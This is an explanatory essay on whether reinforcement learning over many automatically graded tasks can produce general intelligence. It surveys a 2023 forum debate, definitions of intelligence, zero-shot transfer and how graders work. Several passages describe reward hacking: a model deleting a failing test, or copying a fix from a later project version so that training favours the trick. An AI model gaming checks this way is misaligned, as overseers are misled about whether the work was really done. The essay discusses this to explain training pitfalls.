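# Can training on many evaluable skills produce general intelligence? Zero-shot transfer and its compute costs

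## The proposal and the five claims it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. One proposed route to it is to train a single model on a very large number of tasks that a computer can score, drawn from as many kinds of work as possible, and to rely on the model's skills transferring to kinds of work that were not in its training. Automatic scoring needs no human judges, so training can continue as long as money and hardware last. The approach also doesn't require anyone to define intelligence first.

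An unusually blunt statement of the idea comes from an exchange on an internet forum, in the comments under a rebuttal of the economist Tyler Cowen's essay *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen's essay appeared on 27 March 2023, and *AI risks* (2023), a blog post of 30 March, links to the rebuttal, so the comments date from the end of March or soon after. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which both sides kept bringing up, was then about two weeks old.

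### The forum exchange

The argument started from a passing remark that future gains in AI might come from letting systems practise on open-ended problems, much as Go programs practise against themselves. A sceptic asked how that could work. A computer can play a game of Go and determine the winner in moments, but the sceptic found it hard to think of an open-ended problem with such quick, clear results. One commenter suggested taking small, checkable programming tasks from existing software, such as making a function faster without changing its output or fixing a bug without breaking anything else. The same commenter conceded that feedback on questions of taste or morality, such as whether a book is good, is slow and costly.

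The sceptic pressed on that concession. No algorithm can score an attempt to write George R. R. Martin's unfinished novel better than Martin would, and nobody, the sceptic thought, could define a reward for solving open problems in mathematics. (The mathematical example has aged badly. A proof checker can score a formal proof, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems.)

Another commenter, here called the proposer, then dropped the requirement that the machine write novels. In the proposer's view, a machine that could handle industrial work, construction, driving, logistics and software could copy and improve itself, and that was enough to make it an AGI, regardless of how well it wrote. The proposer linked to a fuller version of the scheme in an earlier thread, under *Full Transcript*, a written version of Bankless' podcast interview about the dangers of AI, *We’re All Gonna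 Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).

In rough outline, the two threads propose that developers first build a large benchmark, an "AGI gym", with tasks in text, vision, sound and robot control. A program must be able to grade every task, and people must be able to attempt the tasks so that there is a human score to compare with. The tasks must be hard enough that even the top 1% of people fall short of full marks, and each task needs so many variations that a model cannot memorise them all.

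Next, an automated search proposes model designs, and developers train and score each one. A short file specifies each design's neural-network modules, many of them taken from published research, and how they connect. The winning models, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, propose the next round of designs, because designing a better model is itself one of the tasks in the gym.

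The scoring rule favours generality. A design loses points for complicated, specialised parts and earns most of its points on tasks it did not train on. In the proposer's example, a design that plays 100 games and then does extremely well at game 101 on the first try scores far above one that does not. A design would also show generality if, after using a robot to handle fine wire and passing exams in electronics, it built a working circuit in a simulated world on its first attempt.

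But once the search picks designs by their results on game 101, that game has become part of what the search optimises, so the next round needs a new one. The proposer suggested turning failures in real use into new tasks, which would partly meet this need. For example, if a factory robot came across a lump of chewing gum and couldn't handle it, chewing gum would be added to the factory simulator.

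The proposer acknowledged that the scheme would be "incredibly expensive for compute" unless successive designs reused many of each other's components. Each candidate would probably be larger than any model then in existence, and it would have to be trained before the search could score it. Building a good gym would also take a lot of human labour. The proposer was still sure the method would work, and thought developers would pass it over only if they found one that needed fewer resources.

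In the best reply, the sceptic argued that connecting a model with roughly GPT-4's abilities to a chess program and training it on the results would produce a GPT-4 that is very good at chess. Its general picture of the world would not improve, so its score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, would not rise. The sceptic expected most self-play training to go the same way, but was open to correction. Training on a hundred very different games might do more, or it might just not work well. The sceptic believed research teams had been trying this for a decade or so.

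The proposer dismissed those years of attempts, arguing that only scale had ever mattered and that only three companies had been able to pay for it. The sceptic replied that a system that does well on the LSAT did exist, but that it owed its performance to human feedback, which self-play could not replace. The sceptic knew of no system that masters a 101st game after practising on 100 others. The only evidence either side offered was the proposer's brief appeal to GPT-4 and to PaLM-E, a Google model that combines language with images and robot control.

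### How a model learns from text and from scores

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and at each position the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. As pretraining lowers the average penalty, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it is not yet being trained to complete tasks.

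Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* lists two stages that came after pretraining at the start of 2025. In supervised finetuning, the model imitates example answers. In RL from human feedback, the score comes from people's preferences between answers. During 2025 the laboratories added another major stage, RL from verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from an automatic check. The forum proposal depends on this kind of RL.

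Developers now build tasks for this purpose, and the research group Epoch AI describes how models train on them. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, then makes an attempt. A grader scores the attempt, and the training program uses the scores to update the model's weights.

For example, a task might be to fix a bug that crashes an online shop's software whenever a customer empties the basket. The environment is the simulated setting in which the model works. Here it is an isolated copy of the shop's code, with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, and perhaps a time limit. The model reads the error report, looks for the faulty function, changes a few lines, runs the program and reports that it has finished. That whole sequence is one rollout. The grader then runs a set of tests. One of them empties the basket, and the others check that everything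 that used to work still does. The rollout scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Not every task comes with tests like these. Epoch AI notes that a second language model may instead grade the work against a written rubric. Models also game graders. In the shop example, a model with permission to edit the tests could delete the one that fails.

A single score carries little information, so the training program compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass, for an average score of 0.25. In one common scheme, each passing attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing attempt a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The program then makes the actions in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these weights. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every weight is zero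 and the model learns nothing from the task.

The proposer had this second case in mind when predicting where the scheme would level off. In the comments under *Full Transcript*, they argued that a model gets no further signal once it has solved everything in the gym, so it would end up somewhat above human level, a "low superintelligence", limited by the tasks people knew how to write and by the available hardware and robots. Another commenter doubted this, because human researchers who finish a benchmark make a harder one, and an equally able system could presumably do the same.

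These training runs are large. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) mentions thousands of rollouts running in parallel on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Simon Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that models trained this way learn, without being shown how, to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when a step fails. Willison also quotes Karpathy's view that this training gave so much capability per dollar that it absorbed computing power originally meant for pretraining. The models of 2025 were about as big as their predecessors but had much longer RL runs.

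So one part of the 2023 proposal, training on many automatically scored tasks, has become ordinary practice. Karpathy does not list the search over designs among his stages.

The sceptic and the proposer disagree about how the bug fix affects the model's other skills. The update is based only on the shop's code, but it changes weights the model uses for everything it does. An adjustment that makes the model better at tracing a crash to its cause might also make it better at following a legal argument, make it slightly worse, or have no effect. We can't tell which from the arithmetic of the update alone.

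### The five premises

Neither commenter laid out the reasoning in steps. An argument that training on scored tasks can produce general intelligence at an affordable price has to go roughly as follows.

1. Enough of the skills that matter are evaluable. An evaluable skill is one whose results a program or model can score automatically, and reliably enough to train on. Bug fixing qualifies; the sceptic's example of a skill that does not was writing a great novel.
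2. One model can learn many of these skills together. Since they all share one set of weights, training on one skill could wear away another.
3. Breadth improves performance on untrained tasks. Breadth here means the number and variety of different kinds of task in training. A thousand more bugs add examples but hardly any breadth, and an untrained task is one of a kind that was absent from training altogether, not just a bug the model has yet to see.
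4. The improvement reaches far enough to deserve the name general intelligence. A model that learns 100 board games and then plays another board game well has improved on something new, but has not gone very far.
5. The cost is affordable. This takes in the computing power for training, the labour of building tasks and graders, and, in the proposer's version, the training of every design the search tries.

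Premise 4 presupposes premise 3, since an improvement has to exist before anyone can ask how far it extends. The cost in premise 5 depends heavily on both, because nobody has to build tasks for the skills a model gets through transfer.

### If the chess reply is right

The sceptic who gives the chess reply disputes premise 3 but not the first two premises. They accept that a program can score chess, and that a model which already writes essays and answers exam questions can also learn to play very well. If most training of this kind improves only the trained skill, as the sceptic claims, then training on many skills does not improve performance on untrained tasks. Premise 4 then fails too, because there is no improvement to measure.

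Strictly, though, the reply is about a single game. Training on a thousand unlike tasks could raise LSAT scores even if chess training didn't, because what carries over may be whatever the tasks have in common, and a model trained on one game has no way to separate that from the details of chess. The sceptic raised the case of 100 games because of this gap, and was noticeably less sure about it. A commenter under *Full Transcript* argued that nobody expects a chess engine to be good at other games, but one might expect a general design trained on many games to be good at some it had never seen.

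That commenter was arguing against the proposer, who had claimed that a model from the gym would not be much good at deceiving people because no automatic benchmark for deception exists. The commenter replied that a system can have a useful skill without having trained on it. The proposer's claim about deception seems hard to reconcile with the proposal's reliance on transfer. If ability spreads from 100 games to game 101, it may also spread to unwanted skills that were never in the gym. Transfer may be selective enough to exclude those skills, but the proposer gave no reason to think so.

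The proposer can respond to the chess reply in two ways. One is to continue the search over designs. The sceptic was talking about a model like GPT-4, and if models of that type don't transfer skills, the search can continue until it finds a type that does. This defends premise 3 but weakens premise 5, because every failed design requires a training run and nobody knows how many would fail.

The other is to do without transfer. The proposer said at one point that a machine able to do a very large number of evaluable tasks, and at least passable elsewhere by imitating people, would still be an AGI. Such a machine would have coverage, meaning that it is good at each evaluable skill because it trained on that skill. The proposal then no longer needs premise 3, and premise 4 becomes a question about what "general" should mean. But the cost grows with the number of skills. The proposer spoke of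 hundreds of thousands of tasks, and without transfer, developers would have to pay for tasks, graders and training runs for every kind of skill among them.

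## What counts as general intelligence and as zero-shot transfer

A machine trained on every skill anybody wants from it would count as generally intelligent under some definitions but not others. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published definitions partly by whether a system must be able to do tasks out of the box or learn them. The proposer's fallback of training on everything and doing without transfer might meet a definition based on doing tasks, but it is much less likely to meet one based on learning them.

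### Four definitions

The widest definition is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which chooses the actions, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, each with its own rule for giving out rewards and a total reward that never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

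This weighting gives odd results for a machine trained on human work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe and so gets little weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which action has worked best after each observation, because that program picks up simple regularities in a great many environments. Fixing software or running a warehouse presumably takes more bits to describe than chess, so even a hundred thousand such skills would add little to the score.

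Trained skill could still satisfy the definition in principle, if the training covered enough of the simple environments. Legg and Hutter accept this. They respond to the standard objection that a machine could hold a convincing typed conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. They say they don't care how an agent works, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can measure Υ exactly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests a substitute weighting that favours environments a computer can run quickly.

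Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it by building their own knowledge into a system or by giving it more training data. Neither necessarily makes the system better at handling something new. His example is a program that stores situations with good responses, and responds to a new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. Developers can generate unlimited data for a video game, so with enough of it the program will play well. But how far it can generalize beyond its data never changes, because that depends only on its rule for judging similarity.

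OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could only play a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skill. With the notation slightly simplified, the formula is:

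I = the average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], summed over curricula C

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value people place on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
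- E is experience, the relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution.
- GD is generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1. Take the system as it started, and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. GD is the share of a good solution that is still missing.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.5, and both start with P = 0.2. The quick learner needs E = 0.3 and the slow one needs E = 1.8. Leaving out the terms they share, the quick learner scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the slow one scores 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If the test requires nothing beyond the training, GD is 0 and so is the score, however well the system performs. Any number of trained skills is therefore not enough by itself to satisfy this definition. Chollet also thinks a longer list of tasks doesn't help if developers know the list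 in advance. The forum proposal fits the definition fairly well because its scoring rule gave most of the points for untrained tasks.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that this kind of efficiency is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion comes down to it. That seems fair, since an employer choosing between two equally capable systems would hardly care which one had needed more training data. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

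*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its scoring follows a standard psychological theory of human abilities and gives 10% each to general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) got 57%. Physical skills don't count, so the definition excludes much of the construction and factory work the proposer had in mind.

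A model trained on every relevant skill ought to get stuck at about 80%, held back by on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. On-the-spot reasoning means solving problems for which learned habits are not enough. Long-term memory storage means remembering things that happen after training, such as the plot of a film the model watched last weekend. The reasoning barrier is lower in practice, because example questions are public and developers could train on thousands of similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions or use different ones, and they warn that solving a particular dataset is not the same as solving the task behind it. The problem dates back to at least the 1960s, when a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Chollet credits its success to its programmer, who had worked out the method and written it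 into the code.

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop generality as a goal. They argue that people aren't general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with computers. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills, so a system limited to a fixed set of trained skills would not qualify, however large the set.

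They also expect specialists to beat generalists, because capacity is limited and training on one task can harm another. On a generous reading of their definition, a company that could train an excellent specialist for any job within a day would meet it with a thousand separate models. Premise 2 of the proposal, that one model can learn many skills together, would then no longer matter. They don't settle how to decide which tasks are useful.

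Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that brains never have enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Hassabis and Musk may well be right about unlimited resources, but that does little to support the proposal, because its fifth premise is that a practical amount of compute is enough.

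Goldfeder and colleagues make a weaker case against Legg and Hutter. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method is best at every problem, and add that finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each. But the theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so an agent can score well without dividing its resources evenly among them all.

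### What zero-shot transfer excludes

All four definitions allow a system to learn a task before it succeeds. Zero-shot transfer is stricter because it requires success on a task the system wasn't trained on, with no further training and no worked examples.

A model trained on bug fixing, warehouse planning and board games, but never on school timetables, shows zero-shot transfer if it produces a working timetable from a list of teachers, rooms and rules. It may read instructions and reason at any length, because neither gives it a solved case to copy.

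With small changes to the set-up, this would no longer be zero-shot transfer. If the prompt includes three finished timetables from other schools, the model is learning from examples in the prompt, which is usually called few-shot learning. If the training included timetables for other schools, this one is only a new example of a task the model was trained on. If the model submits a draft, gets feedback on which lessons clash and tries again, it is learning during the task, even though its weights stay the same.

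That last distinction is hard to apply to games, because a player often discovers the rules by moving. The benchmark in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The foundation counts every move a player makes on first meeting a game, including exploratory ones, and compares the total with a human's. A reasonable convention is to count success in the first rollout as zero-shot transfer and to state how much the model could learn during that rollout. Later rollouts don't qualify if the model carries anything over from earlier ones.

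### Near, far, and new to whom

Transfer from warehouse planning to timetables is near transfer, since both involve fitting things into limited slots. Transfer from chess to the law school entrance exam, which the forum sceptic thought would not happen, is far transfer.

Chollet uses a similar scale. Telling cats from dogs in new photographs, after training on many labelled ones, is "local" generalization and involves no transfer in the sense used here. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would show "broad" generalization. "Extreme" generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, and Chollet reserves the term "general intelligence" for this kind. Near transfer corresponds roughly to broad generalization, and far transfer to extreme generalization.

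One formula for the distance between two tasks defines the difficulty of getting from task A to task B as H(B|A) / H(B). H(B) is the length of the shortest program that solves B well enough, and H(B|A) is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution when it can draw on a solution to A. The ratio is close to 0 if the solution to A contains nearly everything needed to solve B, and close to 1 if the solution to A doesn't help. H is Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

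The ARC Prize Foundation used a rough proxy to check that its games were different enough from each other. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, a 900-line program that replaced two 1,000-line programs would have met that threshold.

A task can also be new to a model but familiar to its developers. If they know that a timetable test is coming, they could train the model on thousands of scheduling puzzles that include no timetables. The model's success on the test would then be due in good part to their foresight. Chollet uses the term developer-aware generalization for success on tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

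The ARC Prize Foundation describes how developers can blur this distinction on a large scale. A model writes new tasks in the style of a benchmark and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, little in the benchmark is new to the model. The foundation believes this has happened to its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. That is good evidence that the model had been trained on material about the benchmark, but it doesn't show that anyone had targeted the test.

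The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games in its newer benchmark private and excludes specially prepared systems from its official results. No leading model scored above 1% when the foundation released the benchmark.

### The transfer ratio

Premise 3 is that breadth improves performance on untrained tasks. The transfer ratio measures this improvement as the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained tasks from the same training run. Suppose a run raises a model's score from 50% to 70% on trained tasks and from 30% to 34% on untrained ones. The gains are 20 points and 4 points, so the ratio is 4 / 20 = 0.2. A ratio of 0 means that the run produced only coverage, and a negative ratio means that it made the model worse at the untrained tasks.

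A single ratio doesn't show how gains are spread across tasks. An average gain of 4 points might mean 4 points on every untrained task, or 8 points on the half that resemble the training and nothing on the rest. The second result would not support premise 4, which requires far transfer. The ratio also counts every point equally, even though going from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the errors and going from 30% to 34% removes only about 6% of them.

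Some of the gain may come from learning to put answers in the form graders expect, which raises scores on almost every task without improving skill. Developers can check this by training a second copy of the model on answer format alone. If that copy gains 3 points on each set of tasks, the skill gains in the example shrink to 17 points and 1 point, and the ratio drops to about 0.06.

### Hard cases

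A table that holds correct answers to 100,000 tasks and nothing else has a transfer ratio of 0. It can't handle a new example of a kind it covers, because a stored fix for one bug doesn't fix the next. Chollet's formula gives it no credit, since the solutions were there from the start, and it isn't adaptable in the sense of Goldfeder and colleagues, since it never learns. It would pass any of the tests from Hendrycks and colleagues that it contained, but only until the questions changed. Legg and Hutter would not disqualify it for being a table, but their measure gives complicated tasks so little weight that its score would be tiny. The proposer's fallback machine is better than this table. It trained on bug fixing as a skill and can fix bugs it has never seen, so it is unfair to dismiss coverage as mere lookup.

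It is harder to classify an exam that a model has read about but never taken. If the pretraining text included past papers with answers, the exam is not an untrained task. If the text included only the subject matter and some study advice, a pass counts as zero-shot transfer. Often nobody can be sure which case applies, because there is too much text to read through. The transfer ratio avoids part of this problem. Both measurements come after pretraining, so whatever the model could already do cancels out, and only the effect of the later training remains. Even then, that training may only have taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

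A model that fails at a new game but plays it well after an hour's practice has not shown zero-shot transfer. Under a definition based on learning, it may still be more intelligent than a model that succeeded immediately only because it already knew a similar game. Legg and Hutter similarly say that immediate success on a hard problem reflects experience, whereas intelligence is closer to learning quickly. They compare an agent that soon earns a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has earned a total of 36 and the other agent about 90. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer has earned 936 and the other agent about 900.

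So premise 4 could hold even if zero-shot transfer were rare, provided that models learned new work quickly. Hours are a poor measure of quickness, though, because a program may play thousands of games in an hour. Where the model practices also matters, because developers save the cost of building tasks for a skill if the model can learn it on the job, as a new employee does, but save much less if it needs a purpose-built environment and grader.

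People would often fail a zero-shot test. Nobody drives safely at the first attempt, and surgeons train for years. For a fair comparison, Chollet requires that the person and the machine face the same range of tasks, aim for the same level of skill and start with similar prior knowledge. The one that needs less experience to reach that level is the more intelligent.

The ARC Prize Foundation tries to meet these conditions by recruiting members of the public who have never seen its games and designing games that depend only on basic notions such as objects, shapes and gravity. Ten people attempted each game, and the benchmark includes only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

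## Which skills can be scored automatically

The forum sceptic misjudged mathematics, so a general rule for what a program can score would be more useful than a list of examples. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task suitable:

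- Objective: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable: a grader can check many solutions at once.
- Low-noise: the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous: the score can rank many solutions to the same problem, not just divide them into right and wrong.

One problem that meets all five is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can measure any proposed packing and rank it against the others. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks, has worked on this problem.

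Wei supports the rule by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that hard-to-score benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how AI does on work that is hard to verify.

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to verify. Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* gives the example of whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical, which takes a laboratory experiment to find out. A poem that has to follow a set of odd constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy.

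Karpathy, in a post that Willison quotes, says an environment must also be resettable and allow many attempts. Online shopping fails this condition, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematics educator, host Dwarkesh Patel points out that a shop's bot detectors would soon stop a model that tried the same checkout a thousand times. Patel thinks this is a large part of why AI has learned to operate websites more slowly than it has learned mathematics.

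### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

A Sudoku puzzle is a partly filled 9×9 grid that the solver has to complete so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains the numbers 1 to 9. This can require trying many combinations and backing out of dead ends. To check a finished grid, a program only has to confirm that each of these 27 groups contains all nine numbers and that the original numbers are still there. A program can also make puzzles easily, without solving them, by blanking out some cells in a complete grid.

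Integration works in a similar way. A program picks a function, such as x² sin x, and differentiates it by fixed rules to get 2x sin x + x² cos x. The model must then find a function with that derivative. It may have to search for the right method, but the program can check its answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original derivative.

Other tasks are as hard to verify as to complete, or harder. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to do, and inventing a diet, which takes one sentence to propose but years to test. Preparation can sometimes make checking easier. An answer key makes a hard mathematics problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests makes code nearly as easy to check, but somebody has to produce the key or the tests first.

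*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 environments in which answers are easy to check. Each has an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In the sorting environment, the template is an instruction to put some numbers in ascending order, with a blank where the numbers go. The generator fills the blank with random numbers, and a difficulty setting controls how many. The verifier runs an ordinary sorting program and compares the result with the model's answer. The model may not run programs itself, because Zeng and colleagues want it to practise the reasoning involved in sorting.

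An environment that generates sorting problems never runs out of them, but they add examples without adding breadth. *ReSyn* (2026) also generates the environments automatically. This works well for puzzles, algorithms and much of mathematics. The proposer also wanted to include construction, logistics and factory work, where verifiers are much harder to write.

### What each kind of grader misses

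The simplest grader compares the model's answer with a stored one. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for Epoch AI, describe a task in which the model has to find the growth rates of several companies using a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the system many financial traders use. The grader checks only the figures, so a model that guessed correctly, or made two errors that cancelled out, would get full marks.

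Unit tests, like those that graded the online shop bug fix, can pass poor work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and turned down about a third of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't fix the problem. The models had no chance to revise their work, and the newest dated from 2025, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do.

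Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, broken tasks must account for at least 10 percentage points of that score.

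For office software, a grader can inspect the final state of a simulated program. If the task is to change a customer's address in a sales database, the grader reads that customer's record afterwards. It will not detect that the model also overwrote someone else's record unless its designer included a check for that. The simulation can be faulty too. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful.

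A rubric is a list of criteria that a second model applies to the work. For a medical question, it might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for warning about a drug interaction. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 8 out of 10. Rubrics can cover almost any written work, but the score is only as reliable as the criteria and the model that applies them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the model's judgment. Where possible, a model only extracts a value from the answer and an ordinary program checks it. A model judges the remaining criteria.

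### Reward hacking and what laboratories buy

Grading errors do more harm in training than in testing. If a benchmark wrongly passes one attempt in a hundred, its score is too high by about one percentage point. In training, the model can learn to produce the kind of attempt that wrongly passes. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a bug fix. Seven try to solve the problem and fail, and one passes by copying the fix from a later version of the project that somebody forgot to remove. The average score is 0.125, so under the scheme that compares each attempt with the average, the copied fix gets a weight of 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. The update therefore shifts the model toward copying and away from solving the problem itself.

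Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. It was the main worry of the people Barber and Denain interviewed, who worked at AI laboratories and companies that build environments, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One of them mentioned the trick of looking up later versions of a project. A founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of checking.

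The laboratories began with mathematics and coding tasks. Coding was still in great demand at the time of the interviews, but a major growth area was office tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. The laboratories also wanted longer tasks that involve several programs. One founder said that they concentrate on work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Their purchases therefore show that automatic scoring is spreading beyond mathematics and code, but not that all valuable work can be scored automatically.

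Tasks also need to be at a difficulty where the model passes some attempts and fails others. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, all the attempts in a batch of eight would fail about 85% of the time, and all those in a batch of 64 about 27% of the time. A task the model never passes may be impossible, like the ones in OpenAI's audit whose tests reject correct work. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Zeng and colleagues adjust the difficulty automatically, adding harder problems whenever the model gets 90% right at the current top level.

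### Replication training

People write many of these tasks by hand, which is slow. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) suggests replication training, which uses existing software instead. A model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. A grader can then check the new program by giving both programs the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

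Replication training is attractive because it could supply many tasks. Barnett and colleagues estimate that RL on the scale of the largest pretraining runs would need tasks that would take people roughly 10,000 years to complete. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, trained on about six years' worth. Barnett and colleagues' company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so it stands to gain if they are right. They admit that thorough tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom need to make an exact copy of anything. They also doubt that replication training would produce good managers.

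*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, asks a model to rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing the source code. The model's version must match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests, which prevent it from passing by storing the expected outputs in a table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI thinks would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of the toolkit passed all but one of 2,001 tests.

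Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its launch with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The models had probably seen the original code in pretraining, so some of their success may come from memory, but they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Matching outputs also doesn't show whether the new code is readable, which METR's maintainers cared about.

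### Work that resists scoring

Replication works because somebody has already decided what the program should do. A lot of important work consists of making such decisions, and it can take decades to find out whether they were good.

Patel and Sanderson discuss the example of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Schoolchildren learn a formula for solving equations that contain x², and mathematicians spent centuries looking for one that would work for x⁵. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois then approached the problem through symmetry and laid the foundations of group theory. A grader that rewarded solving the problem would have given Galois little credit, because Abel had already solved it. Human reviewers also failed to see the value of his work and rejected his papers. The theory took about 40 years after Galois's death to reach something like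 its modern form, and physicists didn't apply it to particles until the twentieth century. Sanderson wonders whether a grader could reward small concepts that explain a lot, but doesn't expect this to be easy.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI companies will run short of real problems to train models on. He thinks models get good at what they practise, and that developers have little for them to practise on outside coding. The internet contains programmers' actual work, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. For example, a model that has read plenty of advice about the game Dominion can write convincingly about strategy without being able to win.

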